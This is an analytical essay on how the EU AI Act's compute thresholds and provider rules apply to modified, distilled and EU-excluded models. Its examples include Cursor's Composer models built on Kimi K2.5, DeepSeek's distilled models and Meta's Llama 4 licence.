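Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said Kimi K2.5 accounted for roughly a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, according to eWeek. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the figure as a quarter of the pre-training. If he meant pre-training, Cursor's share of the total compute is even larger, because it also includes reinforcement learning.

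Cursor has been more precise about Composer 2.5, which it released on 18 May 2026 and again built from Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85 percent of the model's compute to Cursor's own training. Build Fast with AI, describing Cursor's chart, attributes 7.5 percent to Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 and 7.5 percent to Kimi K2.5. The K2.5 share presumably covers the further training that turned K2 into K2.5.

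### Estimating the compute

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026). With 32 billion active parameters, the usual formula gives

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

If the further training took as much compute again, as the chart suggests, Kimi K2.5 took about 6.0 × 10^24 floating-point operations in total. This estimate relies on a bar in another company's chart, and a figure from Moonshot would be better evidence. The ranges below therefore allow for an error of 30 percent either way in the original model's compute, and use 20 to 30 percent for "about a quarter".

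| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, Kimi K2.5 | 6.0 × 10^24 (4.2 to 7.8 × 10^24) | The same |
| Original's share of the total | About 25% (20 to 30%) | 15% |
| Cursor's modification | 1.8 × 10^25 (0.98 to 3.1 × 10^25) | 3.4 × 10^25 (2.4 to 4.4 × 10^25) |
| Combined total | 2.4 × 10^25 (1.4 to 3.9 × 10^25) | 4.0 × 10^25 (2.8 to 5.2 × 10^25) |
| Modification relative to original | 3 times (2.3 to 4) | 5.7 times |

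The ranges don't cover all the uncertainty, because Cursor hasn't defined what it means by compute. If its percentages include failed experiments, which the Commission doesn't count, its true share is smaller. If the percentages are shares of chip time, its share of the operations is probably larger, because Cursor trained on Nvidia's recent B300 chips in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which allow more operations per hour.

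### Is the modification above a third?

A third of Kimi K2.5's compute is about 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and Cursor's estimated modification is nine times that.

Kimi K2.5 appears to be below the systemic-risk threshold, and for such models the European Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates as training compute. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts at tasks, which may not count. But Cursor would still meet the criterion as long as a little over a ninth of its compute counted.

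Composer 2 also seems to pass the Commission's underlying test of significant change. On Cursor's own benchmark of real programming work, it scored 61.3, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, Cursor ran both models, and Composer 2 scored 61.7 to Kimi K2.5's 47.3. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Composer 2 scored 73.7 and Moonshot reports 73.0 for its own Kimi K2.5.

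Cursor could argue that Composer 2 is now too specialised to be a general-purpose model, but the argument probably fails unless the extra training erased most of Kimi's other abilities. The European Commission's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, offers some support with its example of a model trained only on code, which might fall outside the definition despite its compute. The final guidelines omit that example, and one of their footnotes treats code as a kind of text. Composer 2 also started from a general model, and Cursor says it answers questions and writes plans as well as editing code.

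### Is the sum above 10^25?

The guidelines count the compute used to train any weights a model started from, so Composer 2's total is about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold. Cursor's figures could be much too high without changing that result. Kimi K2.5 accounts for 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so Cursor's training only has to exceed 4.0 × 10^24, or 22 percent of its estimated compute. In the central estimate, Cursor's own training exceeds the threshold without Kimi's share.

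The Act would then presume that Composer 2 has high-impact capabilities. Cursor would have to notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. Cursor could contest the classification, since the model's total training compute is less than 3 percent of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra and its strengths are mostly in one field. Cursor's own publicity would not help its case, because the *Composer 2 Technical Report* calls the model "frontier-level" and describes its accuracy as competitive with the strongest models of the time.

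### Who is the provider of what?

Moonshot remains the provider of Kimi K2.5 if it has placed that model on the EU market. On these estimates, Moonshot has only the ordinary duties, and Cursor's training doesn't add to them.

Cursor would be the provider of Composer 2, assuming it offers its tool in the EU, because releasing a model inside a product counts as placing it on the market. Cursor trained the model for its own product and was not acting for Moonshot, so it would be the provider even though Moonshot describes the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership. A third company, Fireworks AI, ran the model to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Cursor updated the weights on its own training cluster and sent the changes to Fireworks, so Fireworks looks like a contractor.

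The answer may have changed because SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, according to Cursor (2026). Ehsan (2026) reports that SpaceX has renamed the tool Grok Build. The guidelines don't address takeovers. The Act's usual definition of a provider applies to models released after the purchase. For Composer 2, which was already on the market, SpaceX would have to work out which company in the group now carries the provider's duties.

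Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. If that means ten times the compute used for Composer 2.5, the total is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The one-third criterion won't apply to that model, because it isn't built on another company's model.

### A gap between two rules

Composer 2 is a fairly easy case because the modification is so large. Smaller modifications expose a mismatch between two rules in the guidelines. A provider must count the compute used to train any weights its model inherited, but a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it adds more than a third of the original model's training compute. A modified model can therefore pass 10^25 FLOP without any provider having to act on it.

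Let C be the compute of an original model below the line, and M the compute of the modification. The mismatch arises when

M ≤ C/3 and C + M > 10^25

A company can add at most C/3 without exceeding a third of the original model's training compute, C, which brings the total to 4C/3. That total is above 10^25 FLOP only if C is above 7.5 × 10^24. The gap therefore covers original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Qwen-2.5 72B, at about 7.8 × 10^24, is just inside it.

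Suppose a software company takes an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it with another 2 × 10^24, which takes about 1.4 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so if the original developer had done this training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. But the developer's own model stayed below the 10^25 threshold, and the software company is not a provider under the one-third criterion because its training used only 22 percent of the original compute. It is therefore unclear whether anyone has to assess the modified model for systemic risk.

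The Commission could still argue that the software company is a provider. The criterion is only indicative, and training a model past the threshold at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities might count as a significant change in systemic risk. The company would reply that 22 percent more training rarely transforms a model, and it could quote the firmer wording of the European Commission's FAQ. A fine for failing to notify seems unlikely on those facts. To designate the model, the Commission would still first have to decide who the provider was, because the duties fall on the provider.

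A single modification in this gap is probably not very dangerous. If both rules count compute the same way, the total compute cannot exceed about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, far less than was used to train the largest models.

But the Commission counts compute differently for the two purposes, which widens the gap. For an ordinary original model, the one-third criterion appears to leave out the compute used to generate private training data, while the systemic-risk total includes it. A company could start from a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, then spend 1.9 × 10^24 on updating its parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 on generating data. Only the 1.9 × 10^24 would count toward the one-third criterion, and it is just under a third of the original compute. The model's total would be 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25.

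It can also be hard to tell whether a model is in the gap. The guidelines accept estimates to within 30 percent, so a developer that reports 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP may have used between about 6.0 × 10^24 and 11.1 × 10^24, a range wider than the gap.

### How the April 2025 draft handled combined compute

Under the consultation draft, a company that modified an ordinary model would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the combined compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the company knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original model's compute. The AI Office explained that the original developer would not have assessed such a model for systemic risk, so without this rule nobody would have examined the risks of the modified version.

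In the final guidelines, the Commission kept the draft's rule on inherited weights but dropped the one on combined compute, without explaining why. It may have wanted fewer modifiers to become providers, which is the general direction of its other changes. Or it may have thought the rule unnecessary, since Article 51 applies to any general-purpose model above the threshold. But that would leave open who the provider is, a question the draft had answered.

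| Question | Draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When does modifying an ordinary model make a firm a provider? | Above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Above a third of the original's compute |
| When does modifying a systemic-risk model do so? | Above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Above a third of the original's compute |
| What if an ordinary model and its modification together exceed 10^25? | The modifier has the systemic-risk duties if it can be expected to know the original's compute | No separate rule |
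| What must a modifier with systemic-risk duties assess? | The whole modified model, anew | The duties apply, with no statement on whether the assessment starts anew |
| Can the original developer's later training create a new model? | Yes, above the same fixed limits | No |

The first change made the biggest difference to ordinary firms. Under the draft, a company fine-tuning Qwen-2.5 72B would have become a provider after about 7 billion tokens, but the final text lets it use about 6 trillion before that happens. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit rose from about 3 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

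The Commission was right to drop the low fixed limit for ordinary models, because it would have covered many routine projects. But it didn't have to drop the rule on combined compute. That rule would have affected only companies whose finished model was above 10^25 FLOP, and few of them could plausibly say they hadn't expected the paperwork.

The result for Composer 2 is the same under both texts, because its modification exceeds every limit in the table and the combined total is above the threshold. In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office assumed that few or no modifications reached 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but less than a year later Cursor had apparently used about six times that.

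The final text is simpler for original developers because, as Orrick points out in its comparison, the compute threshold for new models now applies only to downstream firms. Under the draft, Moonshot would probably have needed separate documentation for Kimi K2 and K2.5, because the training between them far exceeded 3 × 10^21 FLOP. It can now treat K2.5 as a continuation of K2 if it built K2.5 directly on K2. But the training compute for both counts toward the systemic-risk threshold, which Moonshot would reach with about another 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

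### Several firms in a row

Several companies often modify the same open model in turn. One might adapt it to a language, and another might then train the result for legal work. The guidelines compare each modification with "the original model", but they don't specify whether that means the first model in the chain or the one the latest company started from.

If it means the latter, the permitted amount grows at every step. Starting from Kimi K2.5's 6.0 × 10^24, one company could add a third and reach 8.0 × 10^24. A second company could then add a third of the new total and reach 10.7 × 10^24, which is above the systemic-risk line, without either company exceeding its limit. Starting from 3.0 × 10^24, it would take five companies, each adding a third, to cross the line.

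If it means the first model in the chain, the second company in this example would be a provider, because its 2.7 × 10^24 is about 44 percent of Kimi K2.5's compute. That reading covers more chains, but it fits the purpose of a relative limit less well, because the company starts from the weights it obtained. It would also treat two companies differently for identical work on identical weights if one of them had obtained those weights from an earlier modifier.

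Poor record-keeping may narrow the gap, because a company that cannot establish its starting model's compute faces a much lower fallback limit, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary model. The second company in a chain may well be in this position, since the first was not a provider and had no duty under the Act to document its training. The second company would then become a provider with the ordinary duties, but it still couldn't tell whether the combined total was above 10^25 FLOP.

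The draft's rule on combined compute would have worked better here. The company that took the total past 10^25 would have had the duties, regardless of the number of steps, as long as it could be expected to know how much compute had been used before.

### One firm over many months

Cursor also releases an improved version of Composer several times a day, using users' interactions with the current version as a reward signal, according to its *Composer* page. No single update would use anywhere near a third of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. The guidelines refer to "the modification" without defining when one ends and the next begins.

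It makes sense to add up all the training one company does on the same starting model, because otherwise the company could avoid the criterion by splitting a long training run into short ones. The guidelines do this for original developers, whose later training all belongs to the same model, but they add that "different considerations apply" when someone else modifies it. They don't state that a modifier's training adds up, or over what period.

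Even when a company's updates are added together, a gap remains between the two rules. Suppose a company takes the model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 5 percent of that figure every month. The total passes 10^25 in the third month, but the company's contribution doesn't pass a third of the original compute until the seventh. For about four months, the model is above the 10^25 threshold but the company is not a provider under the one-third criterion. If the company planned all seven months in advance, the Commission might expect a notification well before the seventh, because the duty to notify can arise at the planning stage.

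The count changes if a firm restarts from the original weights. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Composer 2.5 as a second run of the Composer 2 recipe on Kimi's open weights. If Cursor did not reuse Composer 2's weights, the compute that produced them should not count towards Composer 2.5, but any compute used to generate private training data with Composer 2 should. Cursor also uses earlier versions of Composer to set up the practice environments in which it trains later ones. The Commission's examples of what to count or exclude don't cover that work.

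Law firms noticed these problems early. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025), written two weeks after the guidelines appeared, found them useful but concluded that important questions remained. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep track of their modifications, because small ones may add up to a new model. For a company that trains continuously, that means recording which weights it started from, the compute used to produce them, and a running total of the compute it has used itself. The total should separate parameter updates from data generation, because the Commission may count only the updates towards the one-third criterion but both towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

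## Distilled models and the compute that is not counted

Distillation can improve a model with less than a thousandth of the compute its original developer used, whereas Cursor added several times the original amount to improve one. In distillation, a developer has a strong model, the teacher, write out answers and trains another model, the student, to reproduce them. The student benefits from the teacher's long training, but its compute total doesn't include the compute used for that training.

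### DeepSeek's distilled models

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, along with six smaller models distilled from it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training set of about 800,000 samples. Some 600,000 are worked solutions to problems in fields such as maths and code. DeepSeek had an unfinished version of R1 attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct solutions. The rest, on subjects such as writing and translation, came from its work on an earlier model, V3. DeepSeek made the six smaller models by fine-tuning open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the whole set for two or three passes.

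The samples average 5,355 tokens, so the set has about 4.3 billion tokens. For the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, three passes come to

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (12.9 × 10^9) ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

and two passes to about 1.7 × 10^21. At 40 percent utilisation, that is between 1,200 and 1,700 hours on one H100. DeepSeek assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for its own, similar chips, which would put the cost at $2,300 to $3,500.

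The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on a single try. AIME is a maths competition for high-school students, MATH-500 is an easier set of maths problems, GPQA Diamond has doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
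| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The comparison between the two 32B models is the most useful, because DeepSeek built both from the same Qwen base. The distilled model, which learned from R1's solutions, scored much higher than the one that learned by trial and error, especially on the competition problems. It came within about 10 points of R1 on every test.

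The gains were narrower than these four tests suggest. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B* page lists the model at 46 percent on LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks, and 20 percent on a set of games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had beaten easily at maths, scored 59 and 33 percent. Top scores have also risen since then. The distilled model scored 64 percent on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's testing, while the current best is 96 percent.

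Other developers got similar results with less data. According to its model card, *OpenThinker-32B* scored 66.0 percent on AIME 2024 after training on 114,000 samples distilled from R1, while DeepSeek's version scored 76.7 percent in the same tests. Another model in that comparison, s1.1-32B, scored 64.7 percent with 1,000 samples. But all of these models started from a capable Qwen model, and a thousand samples would teach an untrained network almost nothing.

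*Nautile-370M* (2026) describes a much smaller model, with 370 million parameters, trained partly on a few million documents written by larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Large 3. The developers credit those documents for the model's ability to follow instructions and make better use of what it had already learned. All the training except the final reinforcement learning was done on 64 Google TPU v4 chips within 30 days. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, that training would have used about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. A model this small does not rival the leading ones, but it shows that a small model can draw on the work of several larger models without this affecting how it is classified.

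### What counts towards the total

For the systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission treats the compute behind DeepSeek's distilled 32B model in different ways:

| Computation | Estimate | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's training of the Qwen base | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, if it used 18 trillion tokens as for the 72B model | Yes, because the student starts from those weights |
| DeepSeek's fine-tuning | 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP | Yes |
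| Writing the samples | About 7 × 10^21 FLOP, from 5,000 chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation | Yes, because the data set is private |
| Training the teacher | 142,000 chip-hours, plus the pre-training of its base model | No |

The total is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold, and nearly all of it is Alibaba's. DeepSeek's fine-tuning used at most 1/460 of the compute needed to make the company the provider of the modified Qwen model under the one-third criterion. The Commission could still argue that such a jump in maths scores is a significant change in capabilities.

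The Commission may have left out the teacher's training because an outside firm usually can't find out how much compute it took. Counting that compute would also put every student of a very large model over the threshold, including one as small as Nautile.

Whether the cost of writing the data counts depends on who can get the data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Half a trillion of those tokens come from Llama 3.1 405B, which wrote two trillion so that the developer could keep the best quarter. Writing them took

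2 × (405 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

If the data set is private, the total is 1.06 × 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission. If another laboratory wrote and published the same data set, the total for an identical model is 9.0 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

The annex is less clear about what happens if the developer publishes the data set itself. The developer would probably release only the half-trillion tokens it kept. The exclusion covers publicly accessible data, which the 1.5 trillion discarded tokens would not be. Generating those took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and counting that compute would still put the total at 1.02 × 10^25. The developer could argue that discarded samples count only because they were needed to select the kept ones, so they should be excluded when the kept ones are. The annex doesn't address this argument or specify whether the data must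 be public before training starts.

The annex also doesn't specify how to divide the compute used to generate a data set when several models train on it, although such reuse is normal practice. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) generates each data set once with a teacher model and reuses it to train students of different sizes. DeepSeek used the same samples to train six students and R1 itself. The annex's wording suggests that each model's total includes the full amount. In DeepSeek's case, that would count the same operations seven times, but dividing them among the models would let a developer lower every total by training extra students.

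Newer methods don't fit any of the annex's categories. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher assesses them token by token during training. The teacher produces no data set, and its own training is already finished. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) finds that this adds little compute to ordinary reinforcement learning, but the teacher in those experiments has only twice as many parameters as the student (8 billion and 4 billion). If Llama 3.1 405B assessed a student with 8 billion parameters, the teacher would use about 810 billion operations per token and the student about 64 billion, so the total would be nearly 14 times the student's share alone. The teacher's share should probably count, because it contributes to the student's capabilities.

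*Ask to Distill* (2026) adds another model, trained to write practice questions for the student. Under the annex, the compute used to train that model probably doesn't count, because the model is auxiliary, but the compute used to run it to write private questions does.

### Distilling one's own model

A hypothetical company has trained a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It now trains a new model with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which the large model wrote. Training the new model takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the large model has 200 billion active parameters, writing the data takes another 4 × 10^23, for a total of 2.2 × 10^24.

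If an outside firm did this with the same teacher, it would fairly clearly have only the ordinary duties unless the Commission designated the model. The firm would be the provider because it had developed a new model, and that model would be well below the threshold.

The guidelines can be read in two ways when a company distils its own model. The European Commission treats anything a provider develops "downstream" of its large pre-training run as the same model. The small model would therefore be a version of the large one and count as a systemic-risk model from the start. The company would not need to notify the Commission again, but it would have to cover the small version in its risk assessment.

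However, a student that starts from fresh weights and learns from 15 trillion tokens has had its own large pre-training run, and the Commission says a model begins with that run. The annex also excludes a teacher's training from the count "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Read literally, that would let a provider subtract a model's original training from the model's total by distilling the model into itself. The Commission can't have meant this, because the same annex counts all compute that updates a model's parameters.

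The case is easier if the company makes the student by cutting parts out of the teacher and retraining the rest, because the student then inherits weights, and the compute used to train them counts in any event. If the student's weights are new, the company would be wise to assume that the Commission will treat student and teacher as the same model, at least if the company markets them as versions of one product.

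Some lawyers read the text differently. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that the original model's compute must be taken into account for distilled and quantised versions. That is right for quantised versions and may be right for a provider's own distillations, but it contradicts the annex for distillations by an outside firm.

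The uncertainty matters most when the company never releases the teacher. It could train a teacher far above the threshold, keep it in-house and sell only a student that falls below the threshold. If the student counts as a new model, the company might avoid the systemic-risk duties altogether, even though the threshold was meant to cover developers like it.

### Compute spent on answers

A developer can also spend more compute each time a model answers, without training it further. In a simple version of this from the DeepSeek results, the model answers each question 64 times and its most common answer is used. This raises the distilled 1.5B model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.9 to 52.7 percent, and the 32B model's from 72.6 to 83.3 percent. The gain varies by model, and GPT-4o improves by only about four points.

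*Beyond Training*, a paper from September 2026, compares thresholds in the EU, the US and the UK, none of which attaches any duty to this compute. It sorts twenty measures that a regulator could take instead into monitoring how people use models, verifying what operators report about them, and enforcing limits. One measure is to read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The paper also discusses requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks do, though this is harder for millions of small requests than for a few long training runs.

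Fifteen of the twenty measures rely on technology that large commercial providers already use, but the rating covers only whether the technology exists. It assumes an operator who cooperates and users of low to medium skill. None of the measures is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards built into it. The ratings cover models on commercial platforms, so they largely do not apply to a firm that runs an open model on its own machines. They are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the measures and agreed on five.

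Even where the measures work, they would apply to the model's operator, who is often not its provider. They could also require operators to monitor individual requests, which is much more intrusive than asking a developer how long its chips ran.

### Proposals for closing the gaps

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes adjusting the thresholds to account for techniques that save training compute. It was written before the Commission published its guidelines.

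| Technique | Saving they estimate | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Not applicable | In the US, count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute |
| Distillation and similar reuse | Up to about 10 times | Lower the EU line to 10^24 FLOP for such models, or apply the duties whenever the teacher is above the normal line |
| Expanding a small trained model into a larger one | 20 to 76 percent | Lower the EU line to 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
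| Extra inference | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it |

Unlike the Commission's one-third criterion, the 15 percent figure comes from data. In one set of training experiments, a model's prediction error fell slowly as compute rose, and chance variation between runs was about 1 percent. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore look for a 2 percent improvement, which takes about 14.4 percent more compute. But a detectable change can be much smaller than the "significant change" the Commission looks for. A 15 percent threshold also wouldn't catch distillation by fine-tuning, because DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Qwen used less than 0.1 percent of the compute used to train the base model.

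The evidence for a tenfold saving from distillation is weaker. Some of it concerns model size rather than training compute, and the examples vary so widely that no single factor would be right for every project. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute than ordinary ones, a 2.5-fold saving, which would justify a threshold of 4 × 10^24 instead of 10^24. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) also found that distillation's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank as the training set grew. With 939,000 samples, ordinary fine-tuning worked as well as distillation or slightly better for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

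A lower threshold could also be very hard on small firms. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that regulators could manage it, because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. But a firm that distils into an existing open model inherits that model's compute. The Qwen base took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so someone who spent $3,500 on training it further would have a model over the lower threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that distillation is cheap and that a team of six built one of their examples.

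Under the current guidelines, that firm would still not count as the model's provider, because it used far less than a third of the original model's training compute, so lowering the systemic-risk threshold alone would leave nobody with the duties. If lawmakers also removed the one-third criterion for distilled models, they could impose adversarial testing and incident reporting on thousands of small projects, most of them harmless. A lower threshold makes more sense for student models trained from scratch, like the one with 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, whose developers have spent a lot of money.

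Applying the duties whenever the teacher is above the line, regardless of who trained it, has a similar problem. A 370-million-parameter model could end up in the systemic-risk class because one of its teachers was large. The rule works much better if it applies only when the same company, or group of companies, trained both models. It would then cover the unreleased teacher, settle how to treat a provider's own distillations and exempt outside firms. The company would already know the teacher's compute, and a company that can train a model above 10^25 FLOP can afford to assess its students.

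Any such rule would need to define distillation, which is harder than it looks. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes training some models to copy a teacher's solutions and others to solve, by trial and error, problems that the teacher had written. It classes both as distillation. A broad definition would cover much of the synthetic data now in use, but a narrow one would be easy to avoid. New York's law includes a distillation clause.

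The inference proposal is the least workable. Pistillo and Villalobos would treat a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as if it had been trained with 10^26 when it uses a thousand times the usual compute on each answer. They take this conversion rate from a 2023 study that Villalobos co-wrote before reasoning models became common, and they accept that it varies by task. Customers often choose how long a model runs on a question, so the model's legal class could depend on a setting that the provider doesn't control.

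Testing what a model can do would avoid most of these conversions. Pistillo and Villalobos treat capability tests as a duty for models over a threshold, not as a way to decide which models are covered. *Beyond Training* reports that Pistillo and other co-authors accept in another paper that thresholds need to be combined with capability evaluations. A full evaluation would cost far more than many distillation projects, so lawmakers could require one only from developers that also have a model above the threshold. The Commission could test suspicious cases among other developers' models, which it can already designate as posing systemic risk if they are general-purpose and capable enough.

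## Becoming a provider without changing the model: EU exclusions and in-house use

A firm can become a model's provider without training anything. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer keeps its model out of the EU and another firm brings it in, the second firm takes on the provider's duties. Llama 4's terms probably leave these duties with Meta, even though Meta does not license the model to European companies.

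### What Llama 4's terms withhold

In 2024, Meta said it would release a multimodal Llama model, one that handles images as well as text, but not in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. It later wrote the exclusion into its terms. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which denies the licence's rights in multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with "a principal place of business" there. Both models the licence covers, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, according to ConductAtlas' *llama 4 model card*, so firms based in the EU have no rights in either.

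The restriction does not apply to people who only use a finished product. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page adds that a company based outside the EU may sell products in the EU that contain the models, and may have developers in its EU office work on them. A Boston company can therefore sell a Llama 4 product in Berlin that a Berlin company would not be allowed to build. The page still described these terms in August 2026, so Meta does not appear to have changed them.

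Scout and Maverick each have 17 billion active parameters. Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. The usual formula for training compute gives about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP for Scout and 2.2 × 10^24 for Maverick. Both are general-purpose models under the Commission's test and fall below the systemic-risk threshold, so their provider has only the ordinary duties.

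### The market-exclusion rule

Suppose a Canadian developer licenses a language model to a Brazilian company with an office in Lisbon. The Brazilian company builds the model, unchanged, into a legal research tool and sells the tool in Portugal. It is the provider of the tool in every case, but the provider of the model depends on what the Canadian developer did:

| The developer's conduct | Provider of the model | The Commission's reasoning |
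|---|---|---|
| Supplies the model to the Lisbon office | The developer | The developer has placed the model on the EU market itself |
| Supplies it in São Paulo and says nothing about the EU | The developer | The model reaches the EU market when the tool does |
| Supplies it in São Paulo and clearly excludes the EU | The Brazilian company | The developer kept the model out, and the company brought it in |

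The second case is narrower than it looks, because a developer that posts its model on a worldwide download site without mentioning the EU has probably already placed it on the EU market. The European Commission counts uploading a model for public download in the EU as placing it on the market.

For the third case, the exclusion must be "clear and unequivocal" and cover distribution and use in the EU, including building the model into systems meant for sale there. Meta's terms probably fail this test, because Meta expressly lets the company in Boston build such systems. If so, Meta would be the provider of Llama 4 once the first such product reached the EU.

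If the company in Berlin used Llama 4 anyway, it could argue that Meta's partial exclusion does not count and that Meta is still the provider. The Commission could reply that the exclusion was clear for companies like this one. The guidelines do not address exclusions that apply only to some firms. Even if the company won the argument, it would still not have a licence.

The rule applies only when the developer has forbidden use of the model in the EU, so a firm that falls under it will often have no right to use the model there. A developer might prefer to allow sales in the EU on condition that the buyer becomes the provider. Under the guidelines' wording, that condition is not an exclusion, so the developer would keep the provider's duties whatever the contract said.

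The rule's legal basis is also weak. Article 3 defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and the Brazilian company has done neither. The Commission justifies the rule by its purpose, which is to ensure that every general-purpose model used in the EU complies with the Act. Without the rule, a developer could avoid the Act's duties by adding one line to its licence excluding the EU, and nobody else would have those duties. A court might accept this reasoning, but it would have to stretch the definition of a provider.

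It is also unclear whether a second company becomes a provider when it builds the same excluded model into another product. The guidelines appear to make each company a provider. But "placing on the market" means making a model available for the first time, and the second company could say that the first had already done so.

### An excluded model above 10^25 FLOP

If the Canadian model had taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the Brazilian company would be the provider of a systemic-risk model. It would have to notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55, even though it did none of the training. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate compute before training starts, but that timing doesn't suit a firm that starts with a finished model. Notifying the Commission before the tool goes on sale would be safest.

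Here is how much of the work the company could do with the weights but without the developer's records:

| Duty | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Notification | Estimate the compute, if the developer has published enough figures |
| Technical documentation | Describe the architecture and its own tests, but not how the developer trained and tested the model |
| Information for downstream firms | Write much of it from its own experience with the model |
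| Copyright policy | Adopt one for future work, but not show that the developer respected opt-outs |
| Training-data summary | Repeat whatever the developer has made public |
| Evaluation and risk assessment | Test the finished model, at considerable cost |
| Incident reporting | Track incidents in its own product |
| Security | Protect its own copy |

The training data is the worst problem, because testing cannot reveal everything a model learned from. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) lists a "sufficiently detailed" summary of that data among providers' legal duties. Meta has said publicly that it trained Llama 4 on a mix of public data, licensed data and information from its own products, including public Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta AI. Copying that description would not give an integrator the required detail. An integrator could therefore do much of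 the testing but could not realistically meet all the duties without the developer's cooperation, and a developer that has just excluded the EU has little reason to cooperate.

The open-source exemption would not help, because it never covers systemic-risk models, and a licence that excludes the EU would not qualify for it anyway.

Under the guidelines, an integrator that becomes the provider of an ordinary model it has not changed has more to document than a company that heavily retrains one. The company that retrains the model has to document only its changes and the data it added. The Commission offers no such limit to the integrator, which would therefore have to document training it had no part in.

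### Models a company uses only in-house

An insurer in Vienna trains its own language model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP and gives nobody outside the company access to it. At 40 percent utilisation, the training takes about 140,000 H100-hours and costs about $280,000 at $2 an hour, which a large insurer could easily afford.

The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market when a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The insurer therefore probably has a provider's duties if the model is essential to settling customers' claims, or if it ranks job applicants. It has no such duties if staff use the model only to summarise meetings.

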